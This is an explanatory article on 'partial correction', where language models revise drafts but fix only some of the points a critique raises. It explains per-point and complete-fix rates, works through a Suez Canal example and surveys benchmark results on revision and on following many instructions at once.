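# Partial correction: when language models fix only some of the problems a critique raises

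## What counts as a partial correction?

Partial correction occurs when a language model revises a draft in response to a critique and fixes some, but not all, of the problems the critique names. A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models. The user reads the model's draft and tells it what is wrong or what to change, and the model writes a new version using the original request, its draft and the critique. The user may accept the new version or send another critique, and this can continue for many rounds.

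Chat editing is the most familiar case. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *REFINEBENCH* that about 10% of the 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for some kind of refinement. By a looser count, about two-thirds of work-related writing messages to ChatGPT ask it to edit, critique or summarise existing text, according to Harvard's account of a 2025 study.

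Programmers run the same loop when they review code. On GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, a proposed set of changes is called a pull request, and reviewers comment on the lines they object to. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, may have written the changes and may also answer the comments. GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that hands the agent several review comments at once. The company's guide for users of the agent recommends submitting all the comments together as one review, because the agent starts on a comment as soon as it arrives. A review with a dozen comments is then a critique with a dozen separate demands. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this cycle of request, edit, critique and revision the dominant way people use agents today.

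Developers also train models on revisions. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had people criticise a model's summaries and had a model write several revisions of each. They then picked the revision of each summary that best incorporated the criticism and trained a model on those revisions.

### Points, revisions and two rates

A revision is a partial correction if it fixes at least one critique point and leaves at least one other unfixed. A critique point is one problem or request in a critique that a revision can fix independently of the rest. One sentence can contain two critique points, as in "Make it shorter and add a Spanish translation", an example from the guidelines for human annotators in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) call a revision that does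 only one of the two "partial compliance".

*In-Place Feedback* (2025) lists three other ways revision can go wrong: the model ignores the feedback and repeats its mistake, it damages content that was right before, or it applies the feedback in one place and then makes new errors further on. Partial correction resembles the first, except that the model ignores only some of the critique's points. Damage to correct content is a separate problem, because a revision can fix every point in the critique and still break something the critique didn't mention. This damage is measured by the break rate, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* as the share of criteria that the draft met at least in part and that the revision meets less well.

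Two natural measures of success over many revisions are the per-point fix rate, which is the share of all critique points that the model fixes, and the complete-fix rate, which is the share of revisions in which it fixes every point. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a model revises ten drafts, each with a critique of five points. In four revisions it fixes all five points, in five revisions it fixes four, and in one it fixes three. The model has fixed 43 of 50 points, so its per-point fix rate is 86%, but its complete-fix rate is only 40%.

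How far apart the rates are depends on where the misses fall. Had the seven misses landed in seven different drafts, only three drafts would be complete. Had five of them landed in one draft and two in another, eight would be. The same 86% is therefore compatible with a complete-fix rate of anything from 30% to 80%. For critiques of *m* points each, a per-point fix rate *p* confines the complete-fix rate *C* to a range:

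max(0, 1 − *m*(1 − *p*)) ≤ *C* ≤ *p*

The lower limit holds because each incomplete revision contains at least one miss, and the upper limit holds because each complete revision contributes *m* fixed points. Drafts come in whole numbers, so the highest completion rate in the example is 80%, not 86%. If each critique had ten points instead of five, the lower limit for a model that fixes 86% of points would be zero. If misses were independent, the per-point rates would multiply, and the model in the example would complete about 47% of its revisions.

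Which rate matters depends on whether anyone will check the revision. An editor who will check every point anyway saves effort in proportion to the per-point fix rate, but someone who publishes the revision without reading it needs every point fixed, so the relevant measure is the complete-fix rate.

Published measures are similar to these two but don't match them exactly. Lee and colleagues grade each answer against a checklist of yes-or-no criteria (other researchers call it a rubric). They report the share of items met and, as a stricter score, whether the answer meets every item. In what they call guided refinement, they tell the model which items its last answer failed. Both scores also count items the critique didn't raise. If a draft meets six of ten items, the critique raises the other four, and the revision fixes two of them while keeping the rest intact, the answer now meets 80%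 of the checklist, although the model fixed only 50% of the points raised. A revision that fixes all four points but breaks an item the draft had met fails the strict score.

Chen and colleagues' incorporation rate is closer to a per-point fix rate for requests about content. It is the share of items requested in the feedback that the revision covers in full. Their graders score each item 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (complete), and only items scored 1 count towards the rate. They calculate the rate for each report and then average the rates, which matters when critiques vary in length. If a model fixes five of ten points in one revision and the only point in another, it has fixed 6 of 11 points, or 55%, but the average of the two rates is 75%.

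### A worked example

Imagine that a model has drafted this entry for a children's encyclopedia:

> The Suez Canal opened in 1896, and it is honestly one of the best shortcuts on the planet. It joins the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea, so ships going between Europe and Asia don't have to slog all the way round Africa. That saves them loads of time and a ton of fuel.

The editor replies with four points:

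1. The year is wrong. The canal opened in 1869.
2. Say which country the canal runs through and how long it is.
3. The tone is too chatty for an encyclopedia.
4. Cut the entry to 40 words or fewer.

The model returns this revision:

The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, runs through Egypt and connects the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea. It is one of the world's most important shipping routes. Ships travelling between Europe and Asia save time and fuel by using it instead of making the much longer voyage around Africa.

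| Point | Kind | In the revision | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factual error | The year is now 1869 | Fixed |
| 2 | Missing item | Egypt is there, the canal's length is not | Partly fixed |
| 3 | Tone | The slang is gone | Fixed |
| 4 | Length | 56 words, up from 54 | Unfixed |

The model fixed two of the four points, so the fix rate for this revision is 50%. But point 2 contains two requests, one about the country and one about the canal's length, and the model met only one of them. If the editor had listed them separately, the critique would have had five points and the same revision would have fixed three, or 60%. A grader who gives half credit for point 2 would score the revision at 62.5%. The complete-fix rate is steadier, because splitting a point does not change whether the model fixed everything.

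The four points are compatible, as a shorter version shows:

The Suez Canal opened in 1869. It runs for 193 kilometres through Egypt and joins the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea, which spares ships between Europe and Asia the voyage around Africa.

At 33 words, this is a complete correction. It also omits the remark about time and fuel, which the editor never asked to remove. That omission counts as a break only if a good entry had to include the remark.

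Revisions often fix only part of a problem, and this can happen even when a comment looks like a single request. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a reviewer who notices that a program accepts −3 as a quantity, when it should accept only numbers above zero. A later version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, so it handles the reviewer's example correctly but only partly fixes the fault. Alenezi treats such a comment as a set of checks and counts it as fixed only if the program passes them all.

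Researchers who grade revisions have settled these matters with different rules. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ask human annotators for a strict yes or no on the feedback as a whole, so a revision that does half of what the user asked gets the same "no" as one that does nothing. Yen and colleagues instead have a model split the feedback into separate requests and mark each one satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. In their scheme, a revision "addresses some" of the feedback even if it only partly satisfies one request. They also label requests that are interpretive or unclear. The editor's complaint about tone would be a natural candidate for that label, unlike the 40-word limit, because two careful readers could disagree about whether the new version is still too chatty.

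A model should not act on some points in a critique. If the editor had wrongly insisted on 1896, the best revision would have kept the correct year. Yen and colleagues drop invalid requests, such as a software test that contradicts the task, before they judge how much of the feedback a revision addresses. Counting these requests would penalise a model for correctly ignoring them.

### Why the unfixed points matter

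In the revised canal entry, the date is right, the slang is gone and nearly every phrase has changed, so an editor who glances at it may well assume that the whole list has been dealt with. The two remaining problems are easy to miss, because a reader can't see that a fact is missing just by looking at the page, and few people count words. An unchanged revision would do less harm, since the editor would notice at once and ask again.

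In software, the false reassurance can also come from the tools. Alenezi separates three events that are easy to confuse: someone applies a suggested edit, someone closes the comment thread, and the fault goes away. Reformatting the lines under a comment can make the comment outdated without changing how the program behaves. GitHub tells users to review its agent's work thoroughly before merging it. This is sound advice, but it means users must do some of the work the agent was meant to save them.

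Leaving the checking to another model isn't reliable either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to choose the better revision from pairs in which only one had fixed the fault the user named, and it often chose the one that hadn't.

A model that trains on revisions learns to imitate the whole text, including any faults the revision failed to fix, so the 56-word canal entry would serve as an example of a good answer to the editor. Scheurer and colleagues limited this risk by asking their annotators to name only the most important shortcoming of each summary. The risk returns with longer critiques, because even the best of several candidate revisions may be only partly corrected.

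### Which points get fixed?

A common hypothesis is that models fix the first point in a critique, or the most salient one, and neglect the rest. This combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. A position effect would mean that models fix the same point more often when it is at the top of the list than when it is at the bottom. If salience matters, models would tend to fix a glaring or strongly worded point wherever it appears.

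The canal entry fits either claim, but ease could also explain it. The wrong year came first in the critique and was the most embarrassing fault in the draft, but it was also the easiest to fix, since the editor supplied the answer. An experimenter could keep the draft fixed and shuffle the list. If the model corrects the year just as often when it comes fourth, position is not the reason. To separate salience from ease, the experimenter would have to change the emphasis on a fault without changing how hard the fix is, for instance by calling the word limit the most important point in one version of the critique and listing it without comment in another.

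## How often do models fix only some of the problems raised?

In the largest count, published in October 2026, Yen and colleagues had a model label 842 revisions, of which 44% met every request in the feedback, 34% met some and 22% met none. Lee and colleagues reported better results in November 2025, when their best models went from fully correct answers on less than 20% of the problems to more than 98%. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 44% is for single revisions, whereas Lee and colleagues' models had revised their answers four times.

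### Requests met, one revision at a time

Seq@K measures how well a model uses feedback. The model attempts a task, and the run ends if the attempt passes. If it fails, the model gets feedback and tries again, with its earlier attempts and their feedback in view. K is the number of attempts allowed, so Seq@5 is the share of tasks a model solves within five attempts.

The more common measure, Pass@K, also allows K attempts, but the model starts each one from scratch and never learns what was wrong. Yen and colleagues compared the two measures across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Models' gains from extra fresh attempts had a correlation of −0.08 with their gains from feedback, so the former are a poor guide to how a model will handle a critique.

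A pass or fail for the whole task doesn't show what became of each request, so the researchers also looked inside the runs. They took runs whose first attempt had failed and examined each step from an attempt, through the feedback on it, to the next attempt. The revisions came from four settings:

| Tasks | Feedback | Models revising | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF (complex instructions), graded by o3-mini | The grader's verdict on each rubric item | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro | 153 |
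| AdvancedIF, graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The grader's verdict on each rubric item | Eight models | 256 |
| CLBench DKR (reasoning with specialist knowledge) | Probing questions from GPT-5.2, which could see the rubric | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.6 Max | 290 |
| MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro (Python programming) | Details of failed tests, two at most | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 336 |

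That makes 1,035 revisions on 102 tasks. The researchers left out 62 revisions on four programming tasks with defective specifications, and another 131 because the feedback contained no valid request. The percentages are based on the remaining 842.

Claude Opus 5.5 did the labelling. It saw the task, the rubric, the attempts and the feedback, but not the name of the model under test or the grader's verdict. For each request it marked, it quoted the passage it relied on. By these labels, 186 revisions met none of the requests, 289 met some and 367 met all. Of the 656 revisions that met at least one request, 44% met only some.

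To check the labels, Claude Sonnet independently categorized 165 of the revisions and agreed with the original label on 80% of them. Kappa was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest on the specialist-knowledge tasks, at 0.53. Claude Opus then settled the disagreements, which left the conclusions unchanged. This is decent evidence that the labels are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because both labellers are Claude models and may share blind spots. Three of the models being tested are also Claude models.

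In one example of partial correction, a run that the researchers read by hand, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast package for ethical problems and wrote the feedback on its own attempts. Its feedback on the first attempt included questions about whether the review kept to a three-level scheme of status labels and whether any language "paints a whole category of people". The second attempt met the requirement to flag damaging generalisations about groups but not the requirement about labels, which GPT-5.2 met only on its fourth attempt.

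### What the 34% includes

Yen and colleagues' middle category is broader than partial correction, because a revision can fall into it by partly meeting a single request. Suppose the editor of the canal entry had asked only for the country and the canal's length, and the labeller had treated that as one request. A revision that named Egypt but omitted the length would count as addressing "some" of the feedback, even though the critique made no other request.

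The labeller also counted a request as met if the earlier attempt had already met it and the new one still did, so a revision can be put in the middle category without fixing anything. Both rules add revisions to that category that aren't partial corrections, without excluding any that are. If the labels are right, then, at most 34% of the revisions in this set are partial corrections.

Every critique in the set that makes only one request lowers the 34% figure, because a model can't partially correct such a critique. An editor who sends four points at a time might therefore see partial corrections more often.

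The set also overrepresents hard cases. A run stops as soon as an attempt passes, so a model that succeeds on its first revision contributes one revision, while a model that keeps failing contributes as many as four. Someone revising ordinary drafts would probably see a higher share of complete revisions.

The labels correlate with success on the next attempt. Revisions that met none of the requests almost never passed, and some of these were the old answer resubmitted unchanged. Revisions that met some of the requests passed more often. Many revisions that met every request still failed, particularly on the instruction-following and specialist-knowledge tasks, because fixing one problem can make the answer fail a criterion it had met before.

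### Most points fixed, few tasks finished

Yen and colleagues also counted individual criteria on the specialist-knowledge tasks. They took every rubric criterion that a model's first attempt had failed and checked whether the best of its later attempts met it. With feedback from a critic that knew the rubric, the models repaired about three-quarters of the failed criteria. They solved far fewer of the tasks outright:

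| Model | Failed criteria repaired | Tasks solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 72% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 27% |

The repair figures resemble the share of raised problems that a model fixes, although they include criteria that the feedback may not have mentioned. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 repaired almost the same share of criteria, but Opus 4.7 finished two-thirds more tasks.

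A study using feedback from real users found a somewhat higher rate of complete fixes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, improve answers that users had complained about. On the hard prompts, 54.7% of the new answers dealt with the complaint. But when the model revised answers without seeing the feedback, 48.5% still dealt with it. A capable model fixes many faults just by rewriting the text, so the fix rate overstates how much the critique helped. Answers were also marked only yes or no, so the 45.3% that failed when the model saw the feedback include both partial corrections and complete failures.

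### Completing a checklist over five turns

Lee and colleagues built RefineBench from 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Nearly half are in mathematics or statistics, and the rest include essay questions from the California bar exam and South Korean university entrance tests. Each problem has a checklist, with 9.9 items on average and 23 at most. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the items and judged 96% appropriate.

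In guided refinement, GPT-4.1 grades the model's answer against the checklist. The researchers then turn each failed item from a question into an instruction, so that "Does the response accurately…?" becomes "The response should accurately…", and ask the model to refine its answer using this feedback. Turn 1 is the draft and the cycle repeats up to turn 5, so the model can make up to four revisions, each with a new list of the items that still fail.

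The table gives the percentage of answers that met every item. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how many of the failing drafts met every item after the first revision.

| Model | Turn 1 (draft) | Turn 2 (first revision) | Turn 5 (fourth revision) | Failing drafts completed by first revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 81.7 | 98.4 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 76.9 | 95.5 | 69.8 |
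| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 64.8 | 79.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 15.9 | 30.1 | 14.7 |

If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the percentages at turns 1 and 2, the last column is

100 × (*P*₂ − *P*₁) / (100 − *P*₁)

For Claude Opus 4.1, 81.3% of drafts were incomplete. The first revision raised the share of complete answers by 63 percentage points, or 77.5% of the possible gain. This increase is net, so any complete draft that the revision made incomplete would reduce it.

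After one round of explicit feedback, the strongest model in the table left roughly a quarter of its failing drafts incomplete, GPT-5 left about half, and the smallest Llama model left 85%. Some of those revisions may have fixed nothing, and a score for the whole answer can't separate them from partial corrections. Judging by the average item scores, though, the incomplete answers look like partial corrections. After its first revision, Claude Opus 4.1 met 96.6% of checklist items on average across complete and incomplete answers. Subtracting the complete answers shows that the incomplete ones met about 81% of their items, which on a ten-item checklist means about two were missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's incomplete answers met about 78% of their items, and Llama-3.1-70B's met about 71%.

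GPT-5 is different because its incomplete answers after the first revision met only about 16% of their items. A model that missed only a few points would score far higher, so most of these answers seem to have failed altogether. One possible cause is the limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per response, which a model could use up by reasoning at length before answering. Lee and colleagues say a higher limit might change their results. GPT-5's low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that it acts on critiques selectively.

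Later rounds helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.1 fully corrected 69% of the answers that were still failing in its second revision and 43% in its fourth. GPT-5 corrected 26% and 9%. Some decline is expected because the easy cases drop out first, but GPT-5 had nearly stopped making progress while a fifth of the problems were still unsolved.

There is reason for caution about all these percentages because GPT-4.1 both writes the marks that become the feedback and awards the final score, so a model's success depends on GPT-4.1's judgement. Its marks matched human judgements 90% of the time. One wrong mark in ten is tolerable in an average over items, but it can seriously distort a score that requires every item on a list of ten to be right.

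### When the critique leaves things out

A critique rarely covers every fault in a draft. To imitate this, Lee and colleagues ran a version of the test in which feedback could draw on only half of each checklist. The models accurately corrected the failed items that the feedback mentioned, but struggled to find and correct the others.

Leaving a fault unfixed is not partial correction if the critique never mentioned it. The experiment matters because such a fault looks the same as a critique point the reviser failed to fix when the revision is marked against the full checklist. A study that counts unmet criteria without checking which ones the critique raised will record the critic's omissions as the reviser's failures.

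In another experiment, the models received the whole checklist but weren't told which items their answers had failed. After one revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro had complete answers to 70.7% of the problems, compared with 76.4% when it was told what had failed and 30.7% when it had no feedback. The checklist alone was enough for most of the early gain. After four revisions, though, the model had reached only 75.8% with the checklist alone, compared with 94.7% in guided refinement. It could apply the checklist but was much worse at finding the last few items its answers still failed.

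### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the number of rounds. In Yen and colleagues' count, 44% of revisions met all the feedback. If a model fully corrected that share of its failing answers in every round, 0.56⁴ of them, or about 10%, would still be wrong after four rounds. Real rounds aren't independent, as GPT-5's stalled progress shows, but the calculation shows how a model can fail to fully address most critiques at the first attempt and still reach a 90% success rate. Compared per revision, 44% is within RefineBench's range of 15% to 78%.

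Models don't always solve a task, even with extra rounds of feedback. The seven models that Yen and colleagues tested solved between 93% and 100% of 30 instruction-following tasks within five attempts, but only between 27% and 50% of the specialist-knowledge tasks. The instruction-following feedback included a verdict on each rubric item, much like RefineBench's, which may explain the similar results.

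A model wrote the feedback for the specialist-knowledge tasks in its own words. Most of the models received questions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 received direct instructions, but they too solved few of the tasks after their first revision, 17% and 10% respectively. On RefineBench, the older Claude Opus 4.1 had complete answers to 81.7% of the problems at the same stage, so the age of the model can't explain the difference.

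Two explanations remain, and the data can't distinguish between them. The specialist-knowledge tasks may be harder. Most models solved none or almost none of them on the first attempt, whereas they solved 40% to 67% of the instruction-following tasks. Or the critiques may have been incomplete. RefineBench's feedback includes every failed item by design, while a critic that writes its own feedback can leave some out. In the podcast run, GPT-5.2's first attempt failed four requirements, and the feedback didn't address one of them until a later round.

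A stricter pass mark also makes leftover problems more visible. On ResearchRubrics, a set of research tasks where an answer must meet every mandatory criterion and incur no penalties, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27% of the tasks within five attempts and Gemini 3 Flash solved 7%. On HealthBench, where a medical answer needs three-quarters of the available score and must pass some safety checks, the figures were 63% for Opus and 60% for Gemini. The two benchmarks also cover different subjects, which may explain some of the difference.

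### Coding agents and newer models

Tests of coding agents come closest to the everyday case of a reviewer who sends a batch of comments. In *Asuka-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 50 web applications from deliberately vague requests. A second model ran about 16 tests per project by using the application in a browser. A third turned the failures into written feedback, and the agent revised its code. Over three rounds, the agent could write a draft and revise it twice.

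GPT-5.4, running in the agent software OpenHands, passed 56.6% of the tests in the first round, 82.1% by the second and 90.1% by the third, with harder tests given more weight. It completed 52% of the projects, the best result in the study. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had almost the same test scores in each round and completed 46% of the projects. The weakest model, Seed-2.0-Pro, passed about 52% of the tests in Claude Code and completed 8% of the projects.

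GPT-5.4's first revision made up about 59% of what its draft had lacked. This figure understates how well it followed the feedback, because the tester skipped any test that depended on something already broken. If the shopping cart doesn't open, for example, the tester can't check whether it rejects an excessive quantity, so the agent is told about the second fault only after fixing the first. The remaining faults may therefore include some that no critique had yet raised.

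The newest models with relevant results did better, on a smaller test. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted faults in pull requests to well-known open-source projects. Five of these pull requests contained two or three faults each, 11 in total, in separate files so that one edit couldn't fix two by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each worked on every pull request five times. When given an automatic checker's report of where each fault was and what the repair should achieve, they fixed every fault in 22 to 25 of their 25 runs, depending on the model. When they had to review the code themselves, they fixed every fault in 4 to 8 runs.

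A complete-fix rate of 88% to 100% is far higher than any in the Seq@K count. But the conditions were favourable, because the critiques were short and precise and the agent could make a second pass if the checker still found problems. The scoring for these runs also didn't test whether the code compiled. Across all 25 faulty pull requests, adding that test and a check that the new feature survived lowered the success rate from 86% to 69% for Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 93% for Fable 5.1. Wynter's company sells the checker. Five pull requests are also too few to show how these models would handle a review with a dozen comments.

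Evidence from real pull requests is thinner. The closest study is *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* by Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026). They took 465 pull requests that coding agents had written for public projects and had four AI reviewers comment on each. They then gave all the comments to a fifth agent to address in a single pass. They ran the whole procedure with three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 5. But the study was about token cost, and the researchers did not assess whether the comments were correct or the fixes good. They did score the maintainability of the code before and after the fixes, and the median change was zero. This doesn't show how many problems were fixed, since an agent can repair a security hole without making the code easier to maintain.

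Other field studies measure how people respond to review comments written by agents. According to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers resolved over 72% of the comments written by GitHub's Copilot. They resolved 1,100 of the 1,242 comments about functional defects written by OpenAI's Codex, or 88.6%. There appears to be no published count of how many problems an agent fixes when a person leaves several comments on a real pull request.

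GitHub's records can't easily show how often models fix only some of the problems reviewers raise, because a comment can be marked resolved while the fault remains. Alenezi estimated how misleading such signals can be by constructing revision histories for small Python programs, with 441 review concerns whose true status was known at every step. A rule that treated a concern as resolved once the commented lines had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the fault was still there. Because the histories were artificial, this figure doesn't measure how often the rule would be wrong on GitHub. A field study would still have to test the code for each comment.

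## How fast does instruction following fall as instructions are added?

As a list of instructions grows, the share of individual instructions that a model follows usually falls slowly, but the share of answers that follow the whole list falls fast. When Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions given alone and 85% of those given in lists of ten, but only 21% of its answers to those lists followed all ten.

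In tests like this one, the model gets a task and a list of requirements and writes one answer from scratch, with no draft or critique to work from. The tests are relevant to partial correction because a critique is also a list of demands on a single piece of writing. They also allow a cleaner experiment, since researchers can lengthen the list while keeping the task the same.

### How the tests work

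Many of these tests borrow from IFEval, a 2023 benchmark that combines writing tasks with constraints a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Harada and colleagues took 216 of its tasks and made ten versions of each, with one to ten constraints. They drew the constraints from 15 kinds and left out conflicting combinations, such as all capitals with all lower case.

One of their prompts asks for a blog post about getting a good night's sleep. The post must have exactly two bullet points, at least six uses of the letter m, at least two placeholders in square brackets and at least 400 words, and it must avoid the words "reason" and "review". Each of the five constraints is easy to meet, and all of them can be met together, but GPT-4o wrote at least four bullet points.

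Each set of answers gets two scores. The per-constraint rate is the share of all constraints that the answers satisfy, and the complete success rate is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint in the prompt. They correspond to the per-point fix rate and the complete-fix rate for critiques.

The choice of grader matters more as constraints are added, and a lenient grader can hide most of the decline. When Harada and colleagues graded GPT-4o's answers with a program, 57% satisfied every constraint when there were five, and 21% did when there were ten. When they used GPT-4o as the grader, the figures were 82% and 66%.

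### What arithmetic alone predicts

Suppose a model satisfies each constraint with probability *p*, and failing one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. The chance that it satisfies the first two is *p* × *p*. For a list of *k* constraints,

complete success = *p*ᵏ

If a model follows each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that it follows all of them is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for five constraints and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 for ten. The probability falls because a longer list has more constraints to miss, even though each one is no harder to follow.

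| Per-constraint rate | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The same arithmetic magnifies improvements. A model that improves from 95% to 99% per constraint completes 90% of lists of ten constraints instead of 60%. To complete half of them, a model needs a per-constraint rate of about 93%.

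The formula is a baseline for judging real results. If complete success follows this curve and *p* stays constant as the list grows, arithmetic explains the whole decline. If *p* also falls, something else is contributing to the decline.

### From one instruction to ten

The next table compares the baseline with results from Harada and colleagues' writing tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. One assumes the model is as reliable on a list of ten instructions as on a single instruction, and the other uses its actual per-constraint rate on lists of ten. Because the published rates are rounded, these two columns could be off by up to about five points.

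| Model | Rate with one instruction | Per-constraint rate with ten | All ten followed | Predicted from the single rate | Predicted from the rate with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98% | 78% | 100% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 60% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 39% | 66% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 54% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
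| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 72% | 2% | 14% | 4% |

If GPT-4o followed each instruction as reliably as it follows a single one, its rate of complete success would still fall from 94% to 54% as instructions were added, because the chances of missing at least one add up. The rate actually fell to 21% because the model also followed each instruction less often. This second effect was much smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it eliminated most of Qwen2.5-72B's complete answers, even though the two models did equally well on single instructions.

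Harada and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully, using a separate success rate for each kind of instruction. They multiplied these rates to predict the success rate on lists of ten. Across six models, the predictions were off by an average of 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the rates came from instructions given alone, but by only 0.02 when they came from instructions within lists of ten. So the other instructions in a list affect how often a model follows a given one, but after accounting for that effect, the failures on this benchmark look close to independent.

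They also tried to predict complete success from the length of the list alone, using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a probability. On combinations of instructions that the curve had not been fitted to, the average error was 0.04 for lists of five and 0.02 for lists of ten. About 500 graded answers were enough to fit the curve. Predictions were less reliable for lists longer than those used in fitting. For lists of ten, a curve fitted to lists of up to five was off by 0.15, while one fitted to lists of up to nine was off by 0.03. Each curve describes one model on one pool of instructions, so it may not hold for a harder pool.

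A second benchmark, built on short Python problems with up to six rules of coding style, shows that one rarely followed rule can make a model fail almost every full list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied 80% of the rules when given all six. If it had followed each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would have followed all six about 26% of the time. It did so 1% of the time, because it kept lines to 79 characters in only 2% of those programs. Following one rule 2% of the time and the other five about 96% of the time still averages 80%, but the chance of following all six is below 2%. When the line-length rule was the only one, the model followed it 97% of the time. Another of the six rules required a licence notice, a block of legal prose, so part of the drop may have come from having more long lines to wrap.

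### Hundreds of instructions

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, which has the longest instruction lists in this literature. In it, 20 models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Most errors at high counts were omissions, where the model left the word out entirely. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews these results.

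The per-constraint rate declined in three ways. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of words, then deteriorated quickly and became erratic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined in a roughly straight line. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the steepest losses at the start. These curves describe *p* itself, so they are separate from the *p*ᵏ effect. The start of each curve matters most for critiques, since few contain hundreds of points. Models on the exponential curve are already losing accuracy there, while models with a threshold have little trouble.

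Models almost never follow every instruction in lists this long. Even a model that included each word 99% of the time would include all 500 in less than 1% of its reports. In a 2026 test by Eliav, which Kutomanov also reviews, almost every answer from five models broke at least one rule once the list reached 80 rules.

Much of the difficulty in IFScale lies in fitting the words into sensible prose, which gets harder with every word added. The benchmark therefore measures something slightly different from the ability to keep track of a list. A model could easily produce a bare list of the 500 words, so Jaroslawicz and colleagues rejected such answers, along with reports that another model judged incoherent, and asked again.

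### Newer models and harder constraints

Vasileva (2026) tested more recent models in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. The benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 4,527 prompts, each with 1 to 12 constraints. There are 36 kinds of constraint, and a program can check all of them. Vasileva gave the prompts to 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. The strongest models available in December 2026 are newer than any of these.

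Many of the constraints are more like word puzzles than ordinary editing requests. One sample prompt is for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter e, has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Other prompts require an exact number of characters or forbid repeating any word. When given a single constraint, the models met it 71% of the time on average, whereas most of the larger models in Harada and colleagues' tests started at around 95%.

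From there, the average per-constraint rate fell by about 8% of its value with each addition. Vasileva's fitted curve is

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

The curve fitted to lists of up to eight constraints predicted the average rates for lists of nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points. The rate of meeting every constraint fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

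Models vary widely around these averages. The last column of this table gives the number of instructions up to which each model followed all of them at least half the time.

| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | 5 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | Longest list completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 90% | 80% | 53% | 6 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 80% | 66% | 37% | 5 |
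| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 51% | 30% | 18% | 3 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80% | 70% | 50% | 24% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 49% | 43% | 37% | 1 |

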